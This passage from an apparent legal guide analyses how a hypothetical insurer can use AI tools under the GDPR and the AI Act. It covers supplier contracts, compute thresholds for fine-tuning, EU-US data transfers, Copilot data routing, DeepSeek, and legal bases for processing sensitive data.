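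The Commission had bought the software under a 2021 licensing agreement. The EDPS found that this agreement did not set out clearly enough which types of personal data Microsoft could collect for each purpose, and that the purposes were not specific and explicit. This made the Commission's instructions to Microsoft too vague, so the Commission had failed to ensure that Microsoft processed data only on its documented instructions. The Commission also had not assessed whether further uses of the data were compatible with the purposes for which it had collected them. The EDPS made other findings about transfers outside the EU and requests for data from foreign authorities.

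The EDPS addressed all of these findings to the Commission as controller. It reprimanded the Commission and ordered it to bring its use of the software into compliance by 9 December 2024. From that date, the Commission also had to stop data flows to countries that the EU does not recognise as offering adequate protection. It could keep using the software in the meantime, because the EDPS took into account its need to carry out its public tasks. heise online's *Microsoft 365* reported that the Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court.

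The Commission submitted a compliance report in December 2024. After more talks, the EDPS concluded in a letter of 11 July 2025 that the Commission had remedied the infringements, and closed the proceedings. According to *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025), the Commission had specified which types of data are processed and for what purposes. It had also changed the contract, the technical settings and its own organisation so that Microsoft and its subcontractors act only on documented instructions. New clauses limit when Microsoft may disclose data to authorities without telling the Commission.

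The case arose under Regulation 2018/1725, as EDPS v SRB did, but that regulation's rules on processors closely follow the GDPR's. In *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 breached data protection law*, the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran concludes that private-sector controllers using Microsoft 365 or similar cloud services should check that their processing agreements are detailed enough.

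An insurer with 400 employees has much less bargaining power than the Commission, which needed more than a year after the decision to obtain its changes. Other EU institutions that buy under the Commission's agreement can get the improved terms, but private customers have to rely on Microsoft's general terms. The closure does not certify those general terms. The EDPS stressed that it had examined only certain provisions and had not confirmed that the Commission complied with the rest. The listed findings also do not mention Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which public bodies have assessed in separate publications.

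The insurer can do by itself the part of the work that the Commission neglected. For each tool, it can list which data go in and for what purpose, and attach the list to the contract or at least keep the two together. It can then switch off the features that the list does not cover.

### Business terms at Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's commitments are in three documents, according to Redress Compliance (2026), a consultancy that advises companies on negotiating software licences. A customer agreement sets the commercial terms, the Product Terms contain the commitments for each service, and the Data Protection Addendum contains the privacy terms. Redress Compliance reports that Microsoft does not by default train foundation models, the large general models behind its products, on customer data. It still advises customers to get this confirmed in writing for the services they use. The consultancy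 has a commercial interest in giving such advice, but asking for the confirmation costs nothing.

Microsoft dates its current addendum November 2026, but some customers may be bound by an earlier edition. Under the February 2025 edition, the terms in force when a customer bought or renewed a subscription applied unchanged until that subscription ended (Microsoft, 2025). If that rule still holds, an insurer that renewed in September 2026 is bound by an earlier edition and should keep a copy of it.

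The addendum also has exceptions, which matter more than the date. Microsoft excludes a service called Web IQ and the use of Bing search results in its developer platform Foundry. Its general Privacy Statement applies to these instead, and Microsoft warns that customer data sent to Web IQ will leave the customer's compliance and geographical boundary. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks online terms, the Privacy Statement says that Microsoft may use data to train and fine-tune its AI models. This does not establish that Microsoft trains on business searches, but a customer loses the addendum's protection for any query that goes through these features. If a developer adds web search to the insurer's chatbot, a customer's question about cover for a diagnosis could go through one of them.

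Microsoft has also shortened its notice of new subcontractors for AI functions to 30 days, while other subcontractors remain on a longer period, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days*. The shorter period can apply to subcontractors that supply the models behind Copilot, provide safety testing or supply the software that coordinates AI agents. A company has about a month to notice a new model supplier, review it and object before its data go there.

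OpenAI mainly distinguishes between business and consumer products. *Responsible AI in Business* reports, based on OpenAI's own statements, that OpenAI does not by default train on content from its API or from ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, and that it supports a data processing agreement for these products. Users of ChatGPT Free and Plus have to opt out to keep their content from being used to improve the models. On training, the two suppliers' business terms are much alike, and the choice of account matters more than the choice of supplier.

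A supplier's promise not to train on the company's data doesn't limit how long it keeps prompts or who may read them. Article 28 requires deletion when the service ends, which may be years away. AI suppliers commonly keep prompts for a limited time to detect abuse, and their staff may read those that a filter has flagged. Prompts in the life insurance tool may be flagged because a doctor's report can mention suicide attempts or drug use, which are typical subjects for such filters. The insurer should ask how many days the supplier keeps prompts, when a person may read flagged text, and whether either can be switched off for this tool. The guide recommends that the contract cover retention, deletion, subcontractors and transfers, and allow the supplier to train on the data only if the customer opts in.

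### When the supplier uses prompts for itself

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the rules by deciding on the purposes and means of processing itself counts as a controller for that processing. If the contract explicitly allows the supplier to use inputs for its own product development, the supplier is also a controller for that use, under the GDPR's definitions.

The insurer is then passing personal data to another controller. It needs a legal basis, an Article 9 exception if the text includes health data, and a mention of the recipient in its privacy notice. The supplier also needs its own legal basis. It is hard to see which exception would allow the insurer to share medical reports so that the supplier can improve its products.

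Some contracts allow reuse only of "de-identified" or "aggregated" data. Such data are often still personal, so the clause needs the same scrutiny as one that allows training on the original text.

The purpose of the reuse also affects what people can expect the supplier to do with their data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) distinguishes adapting a model to the person who provided the data from improving it for all the company's customers. A policyholder who writes to the insurer's chatbot might expect it to remember an earlier question, but few would expect the question to help train a model that the supplier sells to other companies.

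### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models). The Act itself does not specify how much change is needed. As an indicator, the Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). By this indicator, the company is a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

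If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed value applies instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, for any other general-purpose model.

For many language models, the Commission gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, counted again each time the model goes through the same text. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes an open model with 70 billion parameters on 10,000 past job applications of 2,000 tokens each, and runs through them three times. D is then 60 million, and C is about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

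Suppose the developer trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴, about 83,000 times more than the insurer's fine-tuning used. If the insurer knew nothing about the original training and had to use the lower fixed value as the threshold, its fine-tuning would still be about 1,300 times too small. It would need some 13 million applications to reach that value. When the original figure is known, P cancels out because it appears on both sides of the comparison, so the test is whether the company trains on a third as many tokens as the developer did.

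The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly describes the change of role as exceptional. In its guidelines, the Commission expects more companies to exceed the compute threshold as they use more compute for modifications, and it may change the threshold. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A company that crossed it would have duties only for its own modification. It would have to document what it had changed, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content would cover only the data it had added. If the original model carried systemic risk, the company would also have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models. These duties could apply even if the company kept the model in-house, because the Commission regards a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that affect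 people's rights. Sorting job applicants or deciding insurance claims could easily be such a process.

If the supplier fine-tunes the CV tool as it has offered to, either the supplier or the insurer could count as the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case and takes into account who controls the model's weights, which make up most of its parameters. If the supplier fine-tunes the model on its own servers and keeps the result, it is probably the modifier, even though the insurer provided the data.

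None of this changes the insurer's obligations under the GDPR. Fine-tuning on 10,000 applications is far too small to trigger the model provider rules, but it is still a large processing operation on personal data, and the insurer is the controller for it.

### Checking how a model was trained

A developer may have trained its model on personal data without a valid legal basis. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB considered what this means for a company that later uses the model and distinguished three situations.

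In the first scenario, personal data remain in the model and the developer itself goes on to use the model. Authorities judge case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If the developer relies on legitimate interest, the earlier breach counts when its interests are balanced against those of the people whose data it uses.

In the second situation, which concerns most companies, personal data remain in the model and a different controller uses the model. Each controller has to show that its own processing is lawful, so the EDPB expects the company using the model to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully. The company should consider where the data came from, including whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The depth of the assessment depends on the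 risks that using the model creates for the people whose data were used to train it.

In the third case, the developer has made the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The unlawful training then does not affect the later use, although authorities can still act against the developer. Claiming anonymity is not enough, and webinar slides from the EDPB secretariat (2025) describe the standard as high. If, as the Hamburg authority holds, language models store no personal data, nearly all of them would fall into this group.

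A company that uses another developer's model also faces a practical risk. If the model was trained unlawfully, authorities can fine the developer, restrict the processing, or order it to erase some or all of the training data, or even the model itself. An insurer that relied on the model for claims correspondence might then have to replace it at short notice. National law can add to the risk. The EDPB cites Italy, where the data protection code bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

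Many customers will object that they cannot check this. Developers publish little about their training data, and a company that buys a finished product has no access to the model's technical documentation, which under the AI Act goes to companies that build systems on the model and, on request, to authorities. Open models are not much better. The Commission acknowledges that releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data, and the AI Act exempts many open models from the documentation duties.

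One public source is the summary of training content, which the AI Act requires from providers of both open and closed models. Providers of models that came onto the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They may also leave out information about past training that is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, if they disclose and justify the omission. Even a complete summary would show where the data came from, but not whether the developer had a legal basis for collecting them.

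The objection holds if the customer must prove that training was lawful, but the opinion as written requires less. Its examples are mostly things a customer can find out, such as a published decision against the developer, and the EDPB refers to infringements that the customer "could not ignore". Finding no such decision is weak evidence that training was lawful, since authorities have examined few models, but the search does show that the customer checked. Providers of high-risk systems that process personal data must declare that those systems comply with data protection law. The EDPB says that authorities may take this declaration into account without treating it as conclusive.

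The extent of the duty is less certain when the supplier runs the model. The EDPB describes a controller that acquired the model and itself processes the personal data the model contains. This fits an open model on the insurer's own servers better than a drafting assistant whose parameters never leave the supplier. Mondaq's *Data protection and training AI models* reads the opinion broadly, so that customers may fall short of their own obligations even when a third party supplies the model. The insurer has little reason to rely on the narrower reading, because a basic check takes little effort.

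For the drafting assistant, the insurer could read the public summary, search for decisions against the developer, put a few written questions to the supplier and file the answers with the date. For an open model that it installs itself and uses on health files, it should examine more closely the sources of the training data and the evidence on what others have extracted from the model. In both cases, it is worth asking for a clause that obliges the supplier to report any proceedings over the model's training, and another that lets the insurer end the contract if an authority restricts the model.

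## Sending data outside the EU

A processing contract limits what a supplier may do with personal data. If the supplier or one of its subcontractors is outside the EU, the insurer must also meet the conditions in Chapter V of the GDPR. These are meant to keep the data from becoming less protected once they leave the EU. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway count as part of the EU for this purpose, and every other country outside the EU is a "third country".

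### What counts as a transfer

The GDPR does not define "transfer". The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) set three conditions that must all hold. First, the GDPR must apply to the exporter, which is the controller or processor that has the data. Second, the exporter must send the data, or make them available, to a different controller or processor, called the importer. Third, the importer must be in a third country, whether or not the GDPR also applies to it directly.

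Making data available includes letting someone view it remotely, as well as sending a file. If a support engineer in a third country opens a transcript on a server in Frankfurt to trace a fault, that counts as a transfer. The insurer therefore needs to know where the servers are, who can log in, and from where.

| Situation at the insurer | Transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier with no EU office views data on EU servers | Yes | Remote access makes the data available in a third country |
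| A French supplier passes CVs to a model company in a third country | Yes | The supplier is the exporter, but the insurer remains responsible too |
| A claims handler on a business trip opens the insurer's database | No | The employee is part of the insurer, so there is no separate importer |
| The EU subsidiary of a US group processes data, and nobody outside the EU has access | No | The importer is in the EU, although a foreign authority may later demand the data |
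| Someone in the EU types their own details into a foreign company's website | No | A person giving out their own data is not an exporter |

Even without a transfer, the insurer must protect the data under the rest of the GDPR. The EDPB notes that a company may have to bar staff from taking their laptops to certain countries.

### Three routes for a lawful transfer

The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to EU law. Companies can then send data there without extra safeguards. A decision can also be limited to a territory or a sector (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining data adequacy*).

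Without an adequacy decision, companies mostly use standard contractual clauses, whose current text the Commission adopted in June 2021. The clauses come in versions for different pairs of roles, such as controller to processor. Corporate groups can instead have a data protection authority approve binding rules for transfers within the group.

Since the Court of Justice's *Schrems II* judgment of 2020, an exporter that signs standard contractual clauses must also assess the transfer, because a contract does not bind a foreign government. The exporter must work out where the data will go, including to subcontractors, and examine whether the authorities there can obtain them beyond what is necessary in a democratic society, and whether the people concerned could go to court. If the protection is inadequate, the exporter must add measures of its own. If no measure would be enough, it must suspend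 the transfer.

The added measures are difficult to apply to language models. Encryption protects a prompt in transit and in storage, but the model normally needs readable text. In its 2020 recommendations on supplementary measures, the EDPB could not think of an effective technical safeguard for a cloud supplier that needs readable data in a country whose authorities have excessive powers. Whether a company can lawfully send prompts to a drafting assistant outside the EU therefore depends almost entirely on the assessment of the foreign law.

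Article 49 of the GDPR contains exceptions, for example where someone has explicitly consented after being warned of the risks, or where a contract with that person requires the transfer. The insurer could use one to send a policyholder's details to a clinic abroad that is about to treat her. The EDPB interprets these exceptions strictly, and they do not suit a tool that sends data every working day. Staff are also rarely free to refuse when their employer asks for consent.

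### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

The Commission's adequacy decision of 10 July 2023 covers only those companies in the United States that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework by publicly committing to its data protection rules. The framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its commitments. Before relying on the framework, a customer should check that the supplier's certification is active and covers the data in question.

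The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements for sending data to the US, Safe Harbour in 2015 and the Privacy Shield in 2020, in cases that began with complaints by the Austrian activist Max Schrems. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy* (2025) attributes both rulings to US surveillance practices that fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress. In response, the US government set up the Data Protection Review Court, which hears complaints from Europeans about American intelligence agencies. The court is part of the Justice Department, and its independence depends on a presidential order.

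Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision. Because he sued directly instead of going through a national court, he also had to show that the decision affected him personally, as EU Law Analysis (2025) explains. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, and he appealed on 31 October. The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four findings that he disputes:

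- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not undermine its safeguards.
- It is enough that the text creating the review court protects its independence, whatever the formal rank of that text. Latombe argues that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires a tribunal established by law.
- US agencies may collect data in bulk without an independent body's prior approval, if judges can review the collection afterwards.
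- The president's power to update the permitted purposes of bulk collection in secret does not make the protection inadequate.

As of 19 November 2026, the Court of Justice had not ruled in Latombe's case. It might find that the decision did not affect him personally, which would end the case without settling the questions about US law.

A newer objection to the EU-US adequacy decision follows from *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the US Supreme Court held on 29 June 2026 that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. noyb, the organisation Schrems founded, counts 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision and concludes in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the framework has collapsed. The EDPB was more restrained. Its chair, Talus (2026), noted in a letter to the Commission, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, that the adequacy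 decision expressly relies on the commissioners' protection from dismissal, and asked for a close assessment.

US and EU officials defended the framework in November. Duball reports that Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, sees no practical effect from the ruling because the FTC keeps its powers and complaints go through several other stages before reaching the agency. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* (Propp and Swire, 2026) also argues that the ruling does not bring down the review court.

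Greenstein only partly answers the objection. The EDPB asked about the FTC's independence, a factor in adequacy under the GDPR, and an agency can lose its independence while keeping all its powers. But the ruling does not affect the points in Latombe's appeal. In an action for annulment, the EU courts normally judge a decision by the facts at the time of its adoption, so his case may not settle what *Slaughter* means. The Court can consider later events in a case that comes through a national court, as both of Schrems's did. Schrems was preparing a new challenge but had not filed it by mid-November.

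According to Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), the Commission is unlikely to repeal its adequacy decision. The insurer can rely on that decision unless the Court annuls it.

### What a firm would have to do if the framework fell

The Court allowed no transition period when it struck down the Privacy Shield. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company that loses an adequacy decision needs another transfer tool, effective extra measures, or both. The insurer would have to find which of its AI suppliers and their subcontractors relied on the framework, and put standard contractual clauses in place. Some supplier contracts already contain clauses that take over automatically. The insurer would then need to do a new transfer assessment for each tool and correct any privacy notice that named the framework.

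How well the clauses would work depends on why the Court annulled the framework. Klingvall pointed out that *Slaughter* does not affect the other transfer tools, because other institutions oversee them. If the Court objected only to the FTC, signing the clauses might be enough. If it objected to American surveillance or to the review court, the clauses would have the same problem, since US intelligence law applies to the supplier whatever contract it signs. The EDPB said in 2023 that companies using the clauses should take into account the Commission's findings on US safeguards, so an annulment on those grounds would also remove the main support for their assessments. All four of Latombe's grounds concern surveillance or redress. The insurer should therefore know which tools it could move to an EU region, or switch off, at short notice.

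### The meeting transcriber in three set-ups

Suppose first that the insurer's transcriber sends its recordings to the United States. This transfers the data of everyone recorded, including guests from other firms. If the supplier has joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, the insurer needs no further transfer tool, but its privacy notice must mention the transfer and the adequacy decision. If the supplier has not joined, the insurer needs standard contractual clauses and a transfer impact assessment. If the insurer's contract is with the supplier's Irish subsidiary, that subsidiary is the exporter to its American parent. The insurer remains responsible and should ask to see which transfer tool the two companies use.

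In the second set-up, a US company runs the transcriber in an EU region. There is no transfer if an EU subsidiary does all the processing and nobody outside the EU can reach the recordings, but there is one if staff in the US can open them to solve a problem. US law can also oblige American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. According to the EDPB, the insurer must consider this risk when it assesses, before signing, whether the supplier is reliable enough. Handing the data to a US authority would be a transfer, and a subsidiary that did so against the insurer's instructions would become a controller for that disclosure. The insurer should ask the supplier which staff have access, how it responds to demands from US authorities, and whether the insurer can hold the encryption keys for stored recordings.

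If the insurer runs an open speech model on its own servers, no other company receives the recordings, so there is no transfer. A transfer can still occur if an outside contractor maintains the servers remotely from a third country, or if someone emails the minutes to a reinsurer in New York. The insurer then has to handle security itself and normally becomes the provider under the AI Act.

### Promises of EU-only processing

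Many companies choose the second set-up because the supplier promises to keep data in the EU. Microsoft's version of this promise, the EU Data Boundary, has exceptions that an administrator can easily miss.

When demand for Microsoft's Copilot assistant peaks, the model may process prompts in the United States, Canada or Australia, which Microsoft calls flex routing. Stored data remain in the EU, apart from limited pseudonymised data. Flex routing is on by default for eligible organisations whose Microsoft account dates from after 25 March 2026. Older customers have to look up their setting in Microsoft's message centre. An administrator can turn flex routing off in the Copilot settings, after which the model runs inside Microsoft's EU Data Boundary even at peak times.

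TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature could throw your GDPR compliance into question* warned that the feature might put customers in breach of the GDPR. That is possible but not automatic, because the GDPR allows transfers that rely on a valid transfer tool. The more likely breach is that the insurer has told its policyholders their data stay in the EU, or has never assessed processing in Australia, which has no adequacy decision.

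The other exception is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Microsoft made Anthropic a subcontractor for Copilot in January 2026, but excluded Anthropic's models from the EU Data Boundary and left them off by default for EU customers. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, the data go to Anthropic's servers in other companies' data centres, mainly in the United States.

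However, Microsoft has a separate setting for Anthropic's models in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word due to follow in summer 2026. It is on by default for EU accounts created after 25 March 2026, and changing it does not change the general setting. An administrator who finds the general setting off could wrongly conclude that no prompts go to Anthropic. The insurer uses its drafting assistant in the word processor, so it should check both settings and flex routing, and record the date and result. Microsoft has also announced processing within a single country for Copilot in 15 countries, but that commitment did not cover Anthropic's models either.

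### DeepSeek: the app and the model

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot app that millions of people downloaded. Italy banned it, and authorities in Lithuania, Luxembourg and the Netherlands warned users not to enter personal data, according to IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. Poland's data protection authority, UODO, advised extreme caution.

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop transferring data to China or meet the legal requirements for the transfers. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June she announced that the service breached Article 46(1) of the GDPR. DeepSeek stored users' text, chat histories and uploaded files in China, which has no adequacy decision, and had not shown convincingly that the data were protected there to EU standards. She cited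 the Chinese authorities' extensive access rights and users' lack of enforceable rights. She reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025) reported in September that Google had refused her request.

The law scholar Theodore Christakis disputes this legal reasoning in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*. He argues that people in Germany give their data to DeepSeek directly, so under the EDPB's guidelines there is no exporter and no transfer, although other GDPR rules may still apply. He adds that a notice to an app store does not oblige it to remove anything.

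This objection does not help companies, because when a claims handler pastes a customer's letter into the app, the insurer is normally the exporter and DeepSeek the importer. All three of the EDPB's conditions then hold. The insurer would need standard contractual clauses with DeepSeek and an assessment showing that Chinese law leaves the data adequately protected. The Berlin findings make that assessment very hard to defend.

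DeepSeek published its models under an open licence, so a firm can run one on its own servers without sending data to China. The Berlin decision concerned DeepSeek's service and did not prohibit the model. If a cloud company hosts the model, whether data is transferred outside the EU depends on where that company is and who has access to the data.

*Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (Rabiega, Laudani and Veyet, 2026) reports that a group of US senators asked the Commerce Department in August 2025 to examine security weaknesses in Chinese open models. The insurer would also still have to check how DeepSeek trained the model, and DeepSeek, which did not comply with a data protection authority's request, may not answer a customer's questions either.

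## Legal basis and purpose: what a company may put into a model

The insurer needs a legal basis for using personal data, wherever its servers are. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, vital interests, a public task and legitimate interest. Under Article 5(1)(b), a company must also collect data for a specified purpose and may not later use them in a way incompatible with that purpose. Using sensitive data, such as a diagnosis, also requires an exception under Article 9.

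An insurer that lawfully holds a customer file therefore may not use it for every AI task. The insurer keeps the baker's file to settle her fire claim. Drafting a letter to her serves that purpose, but training a model on the file or using it to find people who might buy life insurance serves a different one. The record for each tool should name the task, such as drafting replies to claimants. "Use of AI" is not a purpose, because it does not specify what the insurer wants to achieve.

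### Legitimate interest and the drafting assistant

Legitimate interest fits better than contract as the legal basis for letting the assistant read the policyholder's claim, even though she has a contract with the insurer. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that processing based on a contract must be objectively indispensable to it. Insurers can write claims letters without a language model, so using one is unlikely to meet that test. The file also concerns a neighbour and an adjuster, who have no policy.

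The EDPB adopted the final version of its general guidance on legitimate interest, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on 10 November 2026. The guidelines set three conditions, all of which a company must meet and document before it starts processing. The EDPB warns against treating legitimate interest as a last resort or choosing it because it seems less demanding. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB had already applied the same three conditions to developing and using AI models.

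The company first identifies an interest that is lawful, clearly articulated and present. Opinion 28/2024 gives as examples a conversational agent that assists users and a system that detects fraud. "Answering claimants faster and in plainer language" would qualify, but "innovation" is too vague to weigh against another person's rights.

The next step is necessity. The processing fails it if the company could reasonably achieve the same result just as effectively by less intrusive means. If the letter to the baker only explains a policy exclusion, the clerk can ask for it without mentioning her. If it has to answer the adjuster's findings, the assistant needs the adjuster's report, but not the doctor's note about her son's asthma or the other claims on the same drive. In practice this step largely decides the assistant's settings, and the insurer should limit retrieval to the claim that the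 clerk has open.

Finally, the company weighs its interest against those of the people in the file, considering the kind of data, the possible consequences and what people can reasonably expect. A claimant expects the insurer's staff to use software on her claim, but her neighbour would not expect his witness statement to appear in a letter about another customer's roof. In the EDPB's view, a line in the privacy notice is not enough to show that people expect a use.

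If the balance is close, extra safeguards can tip it in the insurer's favour, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. A processor contract does not count, because the GDPR requires one. Letting claimants opt out of the assistant without giving a reason would count, and it would be easy to offer because a clerk can still write the letter.

With retrieval limited in this way and a clerk checking each letter, the insurer can probably rely on legitimate interest. The assessment covers only this task. If the insurer later wanted the assistant to flag suspicious claims, it would need a new assessment. Its interest would be stronger, but the harm to an honest customer who was wrongly flagged would also be greater.

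### Fine-tuning on past customer emails

Suppose the supplier offers to fine-tune the assistant on five years of the insurer's correspondence, so that it learns the house style. Customers wrote those emails to get an answer. Opinion 28/2024 leaves aside the question of when a new purpose is compatible with an old one, so the insurer has to work directly from Article 6(4) of the GDPR, which lists five factors:

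- *The link between the purposes.* Learning to answer emails is fairly close to answering them.
- *The context.* Customers wrote to their insurer about a problem, and few would expect the message to become training material.
- *The nature of the data.* The emails mention injuries, debts and divorces, and often people who never wrote to the insurer.
- *The consequences.* The model could leak customers' details, which are hard to remove from it afterwards.
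- *The safeguards.* The insurer could mask names, drop whole threads and limit who uses the model.

In *Digi* (2022), the Court of Justice considered a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customer data into a separate database to run tests and correct errors. The Court held that this could be compatible with the original purpose if there was a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the two, but that Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the tests required. Digi could meet that limit by deleting the database, but the insurer can remove fragments of emails from a model's parameters only by discarding the model.

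Fine-tuning on the raw emails would therefore probably fail the test. The insurer can get most of the benefit with far less data, because only the staff's replies contain the house style. It could use masked replies on routine subjects, or ask experienced staff to write a few hundred sample letters about invented customers. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB asks developers to consider synthetic data before they collect real data.

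If the new purpose is compatible, recital 50 of the GDPR suggests that the insurer needs no separate legal basis. Lawyers disagree about how far that recital reaches, so it is worth also writing a legitimate interest assessment, which covers much the same facts as the compatibility assessment. The insurer must also tell customers about the new purpose before it starts using their data for it. Compatibility does not lift the ban on processing sensitive data, which is a further reason to leave out any thread that mentions someone's health.

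### Why employees' consent rarely works

Many companies ask staff to tick a consent box before they switch on a tool such as a meeting transcriber. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people may withdraw it at any time. An employee who worries about how a manager will view a refusal cannot consent freely. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the EDPB concluded that employers cannot rely on consent for most processing at work.

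The Board allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew works in an office, and employees who do not want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day. The transcriber could meet that standard if one objection were enough to turn it off and nobody asked who had objected. If the only alternative is to leave the meeting, the consent is invalid. Withdrawing consent is also difficult, since the insurer would have to remove one person's words from a shared transcript.

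Legitimate interest is usually a stronger legal basis, provided the insurer does not use the tool in appraisals, disciplinary hearings and similar meetings. National law can still require everyone's agreement. Section 201 of the German criminal code, for example, punishes recording people's private speech without authorisation, so a German insurer needs the participants' permission to record even if it relies on legitimate interest under the GDPR.

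### Sensitive data that arrive unasked

The insurer asks for health data only in its life insurance questionnaire, but people also volunteer such data elsewhere. A claimant encloses a doctor's note, a customer tells the chatbot about a heart condition, or someone opens a meeting by explaining why a colleague is absent. The ban in Article 9 GDPR applies whether or not the company wanted the information. In *Meta Platforms* the Court held that if a company collects a set of data as a block, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban unless an exception applies.

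Legitimate interest is not among the exceptions, so passing the balancing test does not satisfy any of them. The exceptions most likely to matter to the insurer are explicit consent, duties under employment and social security law, legal claims, and national laws that permit processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

For life insurance, the insurer can rely on the applicant's explicit consent or, in some countries, on national law. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, for instance, allows insurers to process health data where necessary and proportionate for a policy. Summarising the file is part of assessing the application, so the same exception arguably covers using the tool for this. The consent form must not suggest that only the insurer's medical staff will see the file.

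The exception for legal claims also covers disputes outside court, according to recital 52. It lets the assistant use a medical report to draft a letter about an injury claim. It does not cover the asthma note in the baker's file, because the insurer does not need that note to decide about wear and tear.

The chatbot is a harder case because customers may type in a diagnosis. Doing so is not explicit consent, which requires an express statement, and it does not make the diagnosis public. The insurer can ask for explicit consent when a conversation turns to health, or have the bot pass the customer to an employee.

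No exception in Article 9 of the GDPR allows the meeting notes to record the colleague's illness. The employment exception covers matters such as sick pay, not minutes. The insurer can only try to keep the information out by pausing the transcriber or deleting the passage. If it transcribes every meeting, it will occasionally breach Article 9, so it should use the tool only in meetings where personal matters rarely come up.

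| Tool | Legal basis that fits best | Sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | Legitimate interest | Legal claims, if the letter needs them |
| Meeting transcriber | Legitimate interest | Normally no exception |
| Website chatbot | Contract for the customer's own policy; otherwise legitimate interest | Explicit consent, or hand over to an employee |
| CV tool | Legitimate interest | Employment law for specific duties, such as adjustments for disabled applicants; no exception for ranking |
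| Life insurance summaries | Legitimate interest, alongside the steps the applicant requested before a contract | Explicit consent or national law |

### French and German guidance

The French CNIL has published some of the most detailed advice of any national authority on building AI systems. In June 2025 it issued recommendations on legitimate interest, which it regards as the usual legal basis for private developers. It even accepts scraping public websites if the developer defines in advance what to collect, deletes irrelevant data and respects sites that object. Its earlier advice on reusing existing data tells companies to run a compatibility test when, as with the insurer's emails, they had not planned the new use or told people about it.

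Germany's data protection authorities, which issue joint papers as the Datenschutzkonferenz, have paid more attention to organisations that use AI. Their May 2024 guidance for these organisations covers purpose, legal basis and choice of system. In it, they prefer closed systems, which keep inputs within a limited group of users, to open ones. In October 2025 they addressed retrieval and identified purpose limitation as one of its difficulties, since one search can bring together documents that a company collected for different reasons. For the insurer, this means separating claims files from personnel files before the assistant can search either.

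The German and French guidance apply the same law and rarely conflict. The German papers are the better guide to the drafting assistant, and the French ones to fine-tuning. On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne also accepted legitimate interest as a basis for training when it refused, in summary proceedings, to stop Meta from training its AI on public posts by adult users. That ruling is of limited help to the insurer, because its customers wrote to it privately.

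### Testing for bias with sensitive data: Article 4a

The insurer can rely on Article 4a of the AI Act to check whether its CV tool disadvantages applicants from ethnic minorities. The European Parliament and Council based the article on a substantial public interest in detecting and correcting bias, which links it to one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. Article 4a already applies, although the high-risk duties do not yet. A deployer like the insurer may use it if the bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This part of the article does not oblige the insurer to run such a test.

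The processing must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

- (a) other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
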